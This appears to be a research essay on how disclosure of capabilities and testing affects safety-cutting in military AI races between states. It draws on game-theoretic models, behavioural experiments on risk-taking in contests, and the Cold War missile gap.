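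Luck can also remove the advantage of public information. With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk without luck is 42 per cent under public information and 56 per cent under private information. With luck at *m* = 10, it is about a third under both.

In this model, the case for openness depends on low enmity between rivals and on the chance that they will discover a wide gap in capabilities. A race is safer when luck plays a larger part, but that is not a reason to reveal capabilities.

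### When the loser's system can also fail

In the extension that counts the loser's tests, the winner's safety level has a weight of γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's has the rest. For two states that know they are equal, the safety level becomes

*s* = 2(γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*))/(*me*).

With *m* = 6 and *e* = 0.9, the risk of disaster rises from 63 per cent when only the winner can cause one to 80 per cent when both systems count equally.

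Less hostile states lose less of their caution. At *e* = 0.3, giving the two systems equal weight lowers the safety level by only 15 per cent, because each state values a safe victory by the other nearly as much as its own. The same problem affects air pollution. Since 1985, governments have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to countries keeping more of the benefit of their own sulphur cuts.

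Counting the loser's tests also changes which states are the most dangerous. With private information and enmity somewhat below 1, the weakest states become more careful, and moderately capable states take the largest risks. Their carelessness matters more because they win more often than weak states do. The size of this effect is uncertain because the calculation extends the same private-information formula.

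Because the risk rises in all three information cases, the extension does not settle whether states should disclose their capabilities.

### What the historical cases measure

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of disclosure with four historical cases. The Space Race is their example of close rivals with public capabilities, and they rate its risk as high. They rate the risk as low for South Africa's bomb, their example of a small gap that stayed secret, and for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the gap is wide and public. The fourth case is the missile gap of the late 1950s, when the United States believed it was behind.

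The evidence on Sputnik is about speed and money. The US government gave priority to the Vanguard satellite project and spent more than 4 per cent of its budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966, but neither fact shows that engineers skipped tests. The failed American launch of December 1957 may have resulted from haste, but Vanguard was already in difficulty before Sputnik flew. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the Challenger disaster as a sign that space races are dangerous, but it happened in 1986, long after the race to the Moon. A record of how many ground tests preceded each launch, both before and after October 1957, would be better evidence.

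South Africa's programme does not fit well as an example of a small gap between rivals, because the rivals in the account include the two superpowers, which were very far ahead. The dangers the account describes are mostly isolation and retaliation if other countries found out about the programme. It mentions production risks, but not whether secrecy made South African engineers more careful. Secrecy might well make a programme less safe, since fewer outsiders can check it.

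The treaty case is about whether states enter a race at all. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to a wide and well-known gap that made racing futile. But treaty members also receive civilian nuclear technology, and a member that tried to build weapons would risk a strong international response, either of which could explain the restraint. In the model, moreover, every state races and chooses only how carefully to do so.

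The atomic bomb, their example of decisiveness, comes closest to showing a change in safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long the work would take. Spending on the Manhattan Project rose to 0.4 per cent of US output by 1944, and physicists stopped publishing their results. The first test went ahead despite Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere.

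Only the decision to test was clearly about safety, and by then the team had done the calculations and judged the danger unlikely. The United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at about the same time as decisiveness, and either could have made the Americans hurry.

The cases show that governments speed up when they think a rival is close. But the cases give little evidence that these governments also tested less, which is the part of the mechanism that matters most for military AI.

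### How decisive are military AI races?

In the model, decisiveness, *m*, is about whether the side that is slightly ahead in development will finish first. People also often call a weapon decisive when they mean that it would win a war, but that belief is mostly captured by *e*, since it makes a rival's success more harmful. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the argument for racing to superintelligence assumes states know it could provide a decisive military advantage. A government could believe this and still not know whether a three-month lead today will last until the end of the race.

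Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest estimating *m* from how certain the participants are about the path ahead. By that test, *m* is probably fairly high for the next upgrade of drone autonomy, because engineers already know how to build a target recogniser, and building a better one mostly takes data, flight time and money. But *e* is probably low for any one upgrade.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a RAND assessment that cheaper and more capable uncrewed systems may favour countries able to produce them in large numbers, although sophisticated platforms will still have a role. If leaders come to believe that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons decide wars, the stakes will rise, and so will the pressure to out-produce a rival. A factory's output is easier to predict than a research breakthrough, so this kind of race could have both a high *m* and a high *e*. Countries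 would then be tempted to start production before testing had finished.

In cyber operations *m* is probably lower. An attack may depend on a flaw in one version of a program, and the defender can accidentally remove the flaw in a routine update. A somewhat better team may find nothing useful for months while a weaker one finds a flaw by luck. The loser's tests would also matter, because a badly controlled cyberweapon can spread or fall into other hands. Stafford and colleagues note that criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons built by the US government.

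It is harder to estimate *m* for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI systems. If progress comes mainly from more computing power, the developer with the most chips has a fairly reliable lead and *m* is high. If progress depends on new ideas, *m* is lower. Military use adds uncertainty, since the army with the best model may be slow to connect it to its command systems or to train its officers.

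Experts also disagree about the value of winning. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert views on whether artificial general intelligence would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. A government that expects the nuclear balance to change has much more reason to cut tests.

States may also disagree about *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut safety because it thinks its rival believes small leads are decisive, even if the state itself disagrees. They warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could raise the risk for this reason. A high *m* makes the race more dangerous in most cases, with or without disclosure, so estimating *m* is more useful for judging the danger than for deciding what to reveal.

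### States that choose what to reveal

Emery-Xu and colleagues take the information case as given and leave voluntary disclosure to later research. The formulas for a race without luck give some idea of who would agree to disclose. Suppose each government knows its own capability and must decide, before learning anything about its rival, whether it wants both sides to reveal theirs.

With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, no government gains from the exchange. Those with a capability of 1 or less expect the same score either way, and stronger ones lose. At a capability of 1.8, the expected score falls from 0.81 to 0.65, because the government may discover a close rival and have to abandon most of its tests. With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, every government gains. The expected score rises from 0.17 to 0.38 for the weakest possible government and from 0.67 to 0.75 for the strongest. Bitter rivals are therefore the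 least likely to agree to an exchange, and in this model an exchange is also most likely to harm them.

Governments can also reveal some things and hide others. *Conceal or Reveal?* explains that a state can't use a capability that depends on secrecy to impress an adversary without also helping that adversary prepare a defence. This is more of a problem for a cyberattack than for a drone swarm whose strength is its size. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, which combines formal models with historical cases, identifies three situations in which a state may reveal a secret capability during a crisis: as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. In each situation the state chooses what to show for its own advantage, so its rival may be misled about the gap in their capabilities.

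Some recent models do let states choose what to signal, but the signals are not about capability in a race. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), State A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and State B does not know whether A would use it to violate B's sovereignty. A first sends a signal. B then decides whether to start a preventive conflict, and if it does not, A gains the advantage and either exploits it or holds back. A has to communicate its intentions. More information about A's capability would not help B much, since B already expects A to get ahead.

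In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that may be unable to keep to a safe pace if they can race in secret until they deploy. They conclude that a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress earlier, for instance by admitting an outside evaluator that tracks its research. The firm can then no longer race unseen, so its rival has less reason to race first. The commitment matters because a firm free to stop reporting could do so as soon as it began to race. It is uncertain how a defence ministry could make such a commitment, since few would admit an outside evaluator to a secret weapons programme.

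The effects of disclosure may also depend on whether states compete alone or in alliances. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) studies contests in which each group's best performer counts and an outside rule determines who learns what. When individuals compete, disclosure always lowers expected total effort. When groups compete, sharing information only within each group raises it, while sharing it with everyone can raise or lower it. Effort in the model is not the same as cutting safety, but if the result carries over to AI races, allies that share what they know with each other and hide it from their rivals could intensify a race.

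## How people take risks when they can see a rival's position

The models assume that each side works out what its rival will do and chooses the best response. People may instead misjudge the odds, copy what they see, or gamble when they fall behind. Experiments and sports records provide some evidence of how people behave in races, but none of it comes from armed forces.

### A race between two companies

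*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the experiment closest to the models. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited volunteers online and paired them at random. Each volunteer played the role of a company racing another for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2. Unsafe moves also earned slightly more in each round, but they raised the risk of a setback, in which the winner lost everything they had earned in the race. This risk was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending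 on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups, which had 241 participants in total.

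The rate was 64 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later. But 69 per cent of that group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, and the difference in rates is not statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

The main findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions made after the first round by 338 participants from all three groups. When a player had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.640). An increase of that size would raise an even chance of playing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

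The researchers' preregistered statistical model gives a weaker result. Its coefficient is 0.282, which means odds about 1.3 times as high, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). This model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race, so part of the larger estimate may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than responses to a rival's last move.

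The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one version of the analysis, but in another the drop was about a fifth and not statistically significant. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again. Since players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, the leaders probably included the most reckless people, which could hide some of the tendency to gamble when behind.

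Every participant could see the rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment can't show whether seeing a rival makes people more or less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency among the ways to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, but someone who favours secrecy could cite the same result. If people copy what they see, they become less careful when they see a careless rival, and may become more careful when they see a careful one. The overall effect would then depend on how careful the rivals were to begin with, and these players chose Unsafe more than half the time.

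A setback in the experiment also harmed only the winner. The loser got no prize whether or not the winner's technology worked, which is close to the position of a state with *e* = 1 in the models. The experiment gives no evidence about milder rivalries, in which a state also loses something when its rival has an accident.

### Weightlifters just behind the leaders

Weightlifting competitions show how professionals take risks when a lot is at stake. Each athlete has six attempts and announces the weight before each one, so researchers can separate the risk an athlete chose from the result. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006.

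Weightlifters took more risk when they were a little behind. In sixth place they announced weights at least 1.8 kg heavier than in first, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. The extra risk shrank below sixth place and disappeared after seventeenth. The 1.8 kg estimate comes from methods that account for how earlier lifts affect rank, while simpler regressions in the same paper give 0.65 to 0.9 kg. The added risk was small by either estimate, since each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, or about two points for 1.8 kg.

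The gaps between rivals also affected risk-taking. Athletes just behind the next competitor and well ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg more than athletes with close rivals on both sides, while those well behind the next competitor and just ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg less. Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes took more risks when over half the field was within 10 kg of their score.

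The weightlifters' behaviour partly supports the models' prediction that close rivals take the most risk. Lifters gambled when they could realistically catch someone, but not when they were far behind. However, a lifter with a rival close behind and nobody near in front became more cautious, whereas a leader in that position in the 2013 model has to cut safety to stay ahead. This is probably because a lifter can defend a lead with a safe lift, while a racer in the model always loses ground by being careful. A weapons programme would be more like weightlifting if a failed trial delayed it more than careful preparation did.

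Genakos and Pagliero conclude that revealing relative performance makes competitors just behind the leaders take greater risks. Their data from weightlifting competitions cannot fully support this. At every competition, a public board displayed all attempts and results, so the researchers could not compare these lifters with others who did not know their rank.

Evidence from other contests is mixed. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* reports a natural experiment in which professional teams that were behind did not take more risk in the final stage, although theory had predicted they would.

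### Contests that varied what people could see

Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, came closer to testing transparency. They asked 400 students to predict whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. A student could turn over between 5 and 15 cards before each prediction, but only 100 in a block of predictions. Checking more cards made each prediction more reliable but meant the student could make fewer of them. The score was correct predictions minus wrong ones.

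After a first block, some students continued to earn $1.50 a point. Others competed in groups of five, in which the top scorer earned $2.50 a point and the bottom scorer $0.50. Students saw either the average number of cards the others in their group had turned, the others' scores, both, or neither. Turning a card is a little like running one more test before fielding a weapon. The number of cards turned shows how careful a rival is, and the score shows how well it performs.

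The table gives the approximate number of cards that students turned per prediction in the next block.

| What students saw about the others | Flat pay | Competitive pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Cards turned | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Scores | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| Both | 8.0 | 7.4 |

Under competitive pay, students checked less when they knew more about their rivals, but the effect was statistically significant only for those who saw both kinds of information. These students made about 1.7 more predictions from the same 100 cards than students who saw neither, after adjusting for luck and earlier play. A later version of the study, *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024), reaches the same conclusion.

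This result is a warning for supporters of transparency, since people who saw how carefully their rivals checked were no more careful in a competition. It doesn't show that seeing both kinds of information is worse than seeing one. Eighty students competed with both kinds and only 40 with each kind alone, so the study could more easily have missed an effect of scores alone. Turning only five cards gave the highest expected score, so students who checked less were moving towards the best strategy, whereas states that cut tests in the models end up worse off.

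Players in the company race copied one another's level of care, but Brookins and colleagues found no sign that students did. The players saw a rival's every move and could fall behind because of it, while the students saw only an average after a block had ended. Among students who competed and saw only scores, those further behind the top scorer took more risk, which also differs from what the models predicted.

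Other experiments show that people can respond to a rival's success by taking risks that make no sense. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave students in Norway 100 units each and let them bet any number of them in a lottery. They had a one in five chance of getting back four times their bet and otherwise lost it. In each group of four, whoever ended the round with the most units won 100 kroner. The best strategy was to bet nothing, because a student who kept all 100 units would beat anyone who bet and lost.

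When students learned nothing about the winner, they bet 36.7 units on average. When they learned the winner's total after each round, the average rose to 50.5, and the share of bets that risked all 100 units rose from 12 to 30 per cent. After a high winning total, the others also tended to bet more in the next round. But when students saw that the winner had finished with exactly 100 units, and so had bet nothing, they were more likely to bet nothing themselves. Seeing a careful winner apparently encouraged care, but not often enough to offset the effect of seeing lucky gamblers win.

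The students saw only the winner's total, so they learned much more about bets that paid off than about bets that failed. A military that sees a rival's successful demonstrations but not its failed trials has a similarly distorted view and might overestimate how well haste works. Fuller disclosure could correct this, but Eriksen and Kvaløy did not test a version in which students saw everyone's bets and results.

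Competitors may take more risk when they receive information more often. *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2012) reports an experiment in which people competing for a prize took more risk when they evaluated their investments more often. Earlier studies without a competition had found that frequent evaluation made people take less risk.

### An experiment that could settle the question

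None of these experiments separates a rival's capability from its safety choices in a race where carelessness can harm both sides, but a modified version of the company race could.

In the original version, showing players' progress also reveals their safety choices. Both companies were equally capable, so a player who had gone 6.5 steps in five rounds must have chosen Unsafe three times. The researchers would need to give each player a random capability, such as a bonus of up to one step per round, and hide progress until the race ended. They could then randomly assign pairs to four groups, in which players saw the rival's capability, its safety choices, both or neither. All players would know their own capability, so it would be private information when hidden from the rival and public when shown.

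The payoffs would also have to match the models. The winner's risk of a setback would equal the share of its moves that were Unsafe, up to 100 per cent, and a setback would leave both players with nothing. If there were no setback, the loser would receive a consolation prize worth 1 − *e* times the main prize. Players would earn nothing for individual rounds.

When players cannot see each other's safety choices, this race is close to the one in the 2013 paper, because each player in effect chooses only how often to be careful. With a bonus of up to one step and no consolation prize, µ is 2 and *e* is 1, and the formulas predict that showing capabilities would raise the average risk of a setback from 33 to 42 per cent. With a bonus of up to half a step and a consolation prize of half the main one, µ is 1 and *e* is 0.5, and showing capabilities should lower the risk from 56 to 42 per cent.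 If showing capabilities had the same effect in both versions, the players would not be reasoning as the models assume. The researchers would also need to report close and lopsided pairs separately, because the predicted effects on the two groups are opposite and could cancel out in an average.

An experiment could test the other claim about transparency by comparing pairs of players who can see each other's safety choices with pairs who cannot. If the claim is right, the pairs who can see each other's choices should play Safe more often, because each player can avoid risks as long as the rival does. They would play Safe less often if players mostly copied each other's carelessness.

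The researchers could test how different kinds of rival affect participants' choices by telling participants that they might face a computer program, and having some programs play mostly Safe and others mostly Unsafe. Each program would follow a fixed sequence whatever the participant did, so any difference in how participants played against the two kinds would be a response to the program's moves. The regressions in the 2026 study could not establish this kind of causal effect.

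The experiment would not have to be much larger than the original. If players varied as much as they did in 2026, about 360 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of ten percentage points in Unsafe play when players are shown either their rivals' capabilities or their rivals' safety choices. Each version of the payoffs would need a separate group of about 360. Testing whether the effect of one kind of information depends on the other, as the card experiment hints, would take about four times as many people if the effect differed by ten points.

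Online volunteers playing for a few pounds may behave differently from officers who answer to a chain of command. Repeating the experiment with a smaller group of people who approve weapons for service would be a useful check, even if it could detect only large effects.

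## How secrecy about testing leads states to assume the worst

Military planners often know little about how a rival tests. Suppose state B knows roughly how many drones its rival A has, but nothing about A's trials. Supporters of transparency expect B to assume that A skips many of its tests, rather than that A is about as careful as most armies. B might do so for three reasons. Overestimating A's care may harm B much more than underestimating it. B may take A's silence as a sign of bad results. Or the rivalry itself, and the habits of B's own intelligence services, may bias B's estimates towards alarming conclusions.

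### When one mistake costs more than the other

A planner can assume something close to the worst without being biased. Suppose B has to build defences against A's drones but isn't sure how many A will have, and each drone B fails to prepare for harms it ten times as much as preparing for one needlessly. B should keep adding defences until the chance that A has fewer drones than B has planned for is ten times the chance that A has more. That point is the 91st percentile of B's estimate, since 10/11 is about 0.91.

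If B thinks A has between 40 and 60 drones, with every number equally likely, B should prepare for 58. If the range is 0 to 100, B should prepare for 91, even though the average is still 50. For any range of equally likely numbers, B should prepare for the midpoint plus about 0.41 times the width. Secrecy that widens the range therefore raises the number B prepares for, even if it gives B no reason to think A is stronger.

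American defence officials said openly that they planned this way. US defence secretary Robert McNamara said in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case" when explaining how large a nuclear force the country needed (McNamara, 1967). The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* similarly measures forces against the worst start to a war that planners can reasonably assume. Both standards exclude implausible cases, but the less planners know about a rival, the fewer bad cases they can rule out.

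The same reasoning applies to beliefs about testing. In the earlier choice between full testing (*s* = 1) and a shortened programme (*s* = 0.6), A can mistakenly test fully when B has cut its tests, or cut its own tests when B is testing fully. The loss from each mistake depends on enmity. The table shows these losses and how sure A must be that B tests fully for full testing to be A's better choice.

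| Enmity, *e* | Cost of wrongly trusting B | Cost of wrongly suspecting B | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.275 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 90% |

When *e* is 0.75, A loses nine times as much by wrongly trusting B to test fully as by wrongly suspecting that it won't. If A can't observe B's testing and thinks B is equally likely to test fully or not, A will cut its own tests. When *e* is 0.8 or higher, A has no reason to test fully even if it is certain that B does.

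### When silence is a bad sign

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 why buyers may expect the worst of a seller who says nothing about quality. Their argument can also apply to armies. Suppose every army wants to look careful and can prove its safety level at no cost, and that rivals at first consider every level from 0 to 1 equally likely, with 1 the safest. Rivals would estimate a silent army's level at 0.5, so every army above 0.5 would publish its results. Rivals would then know that the silent armies are below 0.5 and estimate their average at 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would publish too. This continues until only the most careless armies are silent.

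The argument weakens when publishing test records harms an army, for instance by showing an enemy where a weapon fails. If the harm is as bad as looking 0.1 less careful, armies below 0.2 stay silent, and rivals rate their care at 0.1. If the harm is 0.3, armies below 0.6 stay silent, and rivals rate them at 0.3. At 0.5 or more, no army publishes, and rivals keep their original estimate.

A secrecy law can make a state's silence about its tests less informative. Suppose B thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that A's laws forbid publication whatever the tests showed. A's silence then lowers B's estimate of A's safety level only from 0.5 to 0.49. If B thought the chance was 10 per cent, its estimate would fall to 0.24. So when a military classifies everything, its rivals learn almost nothing from its silence about tests. They would learn more if an army that used to publish its failure rates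 suddenly stopped.

State B may still assume the worst if state A's army classifies everything. The secrecy hardly changes B's average estimate of A's safety level, but the range of levels B considers plausible stays wide. B's plans lean towards the dangerous end of that range because underestimating the danger would hurt B more than overestimating it.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz used the term "security dilemma" to describe how states arm to protect themselves and frighten others into arming too, until none of them is safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when defensive weapons look like offensive ones.

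This process can occur even when neither side wants an advantage, if underestimating a rival does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose A and B have 50 drones each, and each wants only to be sure of matching the other. If each can estimate the other's force to within ten drones, both build up to 58 in the first year and 66 in the second. If they can estimate it only to within 50, both build up to 91 and then 132. Budgets would slow them down, but they would have no reason to stop while they could afford to continue.

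The race to the bottom that CNAS describes is a security dilemma about precautions, and it may be harder to escape than one about numbers of weapons. If state B buys 41 more drones, state A may be able to photograph them, but A probably can't tell whether B has dropped half its test flights or kept them all. A may therefore never find out that its fears were wrong. CNAS suggests that similar pressure to reach the market first made accidents more likely with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots.

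Intelligence services can add to the problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. When evidence is scarce, analysts must rely on assumptions about what the enemy wants. Jervis found that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe, so these assumptions can last a long time.

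Analysts also have a personal reason to overestimate, because missing a threat usually harms a career more than exaggerating one. An analyst who believes A has 40 to 60 drones may therefore report 58 as the most likely figure. If a planner then adds the usual margin without knowing that the analyst has already added one, the army prepares for 66.

### Fear of a rival's strength and fear of its carelessness

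Overestimating a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous by making it look close. In the 2013 model, if A is one point ahead and *e* = 1, it can test fully and still win. If its analysts wrongly report a lead of only 0.2, A cuts its safety level to 0.2. It still wins, but the risk of disaster rises from zero to 80 per cent.

If A's analysts instead conclude that B is too far ahead to catch, A gains nothing in that model by cutting its tests. If luck also affects who wins, a weak laggard may gamble by cutting them anyway. With *m* = 6 and *e* = 0.9, a state that is level with its rival but wrongly believes it is a full point behind lowers its safety level from 0.37 to about 0.3.

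If A believes that B cuts its tests, A's own caution can look futile. In the two-way choice above, a careful A loses to an equally capable B that cuts its tests, and still faces the risk of a disaster. A large enough lead removes this reason for A to cut its tests. If A is more than 0.4 ahead, B can't overtake it by dropping from full testing to 0.6.

One good objection to this argument is that a rival that skips its tests may be less formidable. The two-way choice assumes that a shortened programme always beats a full one, but a poorly tested swarm may miss its targets or lose its radio links. Suppose the shortened programme wins only 65 per cent of the time, and *e* = 1. If B cuts its tests, A scores 0.35 by testing fully and 0.30 by cutting. If B tests fully, A scores 0.50 by doing the same and 0.39 by cutting. A should therefore test fully whatever it believes about B, as long as the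 shortened programme wins less than 70 per cent of the time.

In September 1961, American analysts considered whether the Soviets might put a new missile on its launchers before testing it thoroughly. In a secret estimate, since published by the Office of the Historian as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they thought this possible in an emergency but concluded that the Soviets could not have much confidence in such a force.

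Anyone who argues that a rival is both reckless and dangerous in battle should therefore explain how its weapons would work without proper tests. Careless rivals might still cause accidents, and A could reasonably worry that B's drones would hit a customs post. That worry gives A a reason to improve its defences or talk to B, but no reason to test its own drones less.

### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was moving far ahead of the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. But the United States was ahead by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. With declassified records, we can compare what American intelligence believed with what the Soviets had.

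Americans had good reason to fear another surprise. According to David (2020), US intelligence had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time, including the first ICBM tests and the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite.

The first large estimate of Soviet missiles grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers, which Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. In July 1955, American attachés in Moscow reported 28 long-range Bison bombers in an air display, and US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. They also believed that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. In 1956 the official estimate was that the Soviets could have 500 within four or five years.

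CIA economists then studied the bombers' tail numbers and found runs such as 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but nothing in between. This suggested that the factory was building the planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. After the Soviets announced an ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, the high estimates of Soviet bomber numbers disappeared. Kaplan writes that the Air Force kept the figure of 500 and its view of Soviet aims, but replaced bombers with missiles. By December, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

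Later estimates were lower. The next table compares the actual number of Soviet launchers with the forecasts that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 and with the Air Force's separate figures. It comes from a CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in the same collection.

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
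| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The lowest forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times the true number. Planning for the 91st percentile makes sense only if the forecast range is wide enough to reflect how little the analysts know, and this range was much too narrow given the evidence behind it.

#### What the analysts could see

American analysts could follow Soviet missile tests far better than Soviet missile bases. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the intelligence estimates, wrote in a draft briefing note of February 1961 that he was confident the United States had detected virtually all successful Soviet ICBM launches and knew something about the failures. The evidence on production and deployment was so poor that he would have preferred to give no numbers. But the missile was the one threat to American security that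 the country could not counter, and Kent felt that the analysts could not refuse to estimate it.

The agencies became less alarmed after observing what they could of the Soviet tests. In November 1958, a panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, the Soviets had carried out only 15. It concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, and the agencies dropped their earlier view that it might be a crash effort.

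But the tests also misled the analysts. Because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, the agencies assumed they would deploy it widely. Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few of these unwieldy missiles and wait for a better one. The tests gave evidence of the programme's pace and of how well the missile flew, but not of how many the Soviets would build.

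Analysts also struggled to interpret the absence of visible bases. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 possible launch sites and confirmed only the test range. The CIA's missile analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whose activity should have been noticeable. But spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* describes Air Force analysts who insisted that the missiles could be hidden there. The CIA history records that analysts decided they could not treat a lack of evidence of deployment as evidence that no missiles were deployed.

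#### Khrushchev's bluff

Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June. Khrushchev also boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes Khrushchev's explanation to his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

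The Soviet Union hid its successes as well as its failures, and most of the country was closed to Westerners. Its refusal to show the missiles it boasted about was therefore normal and gave the Americans no sign that it had few of them, although Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning implies that they should have been suspicious.

#### Estimates that suited their makers

The armed services disagreed in ways that matched their interests. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The CIA's director forecast 400, and the Army and Navy forecast 200. The services added 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate. All three forecasts were well above the 91 launchers the Soviets eventually had.

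In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled that nobody had been trying to mislead and that the Air Force had misinterpreted very limited information. With so little evidence, analysts could honestly reach the conclusion that suited their service.

Comparisons in public debate made the gap look even larger. The Arms Control Association points out that American politicians compared the number of missiles the Soviets could build with the number the United States planned to build. The Defense Department reported what the Soviets could do until January 1960, when it began to report what they probably would do.

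#### How the gap closed

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on a mission to photograph suspected launch sites, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. That August the first successful satellite in the CORONA programme returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp but covered far more ground. The United States needed this coverage because a few good photographs of individual sites could not show that missiles were absent elsewhere.

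Other evidence came from an accident that the Soviets tried to hide. In October 1960 a new missile, the SS-7, exploded at the test range, and secret sources later reported hundreds of dead and injured. Moscow Radio announced only that the commander of the missile forces had died in an air crash. American analysts gradually worked out what had happened after noticing an unusual number of flights to the range and a three-month pause in launches. According to Parkinson and Potter, learning that a second missile was under development weakened the assumption that the Soviets would build the SS-6 in large numbers. News of the disastrous test therefore helped lower the American estimate.

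In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. New satellite photographs that summer supported this. In September US intelligence agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, according to the estimate that the Office of the Historian later published. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50.

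The agencies had not exaggerated every Soviet weapon. Their estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most within reach of Europe, barely changed, and the agencies found that the Soviets wanted more of these launchers than previously thought.

#### What the mistake caused

The apparent Soviet lead contributed to a large American build-up. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. In early 1961 the new Kennedy administration brought forward the purchase of five missile submarines by ten months. McNamara also proposed doubling the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*.

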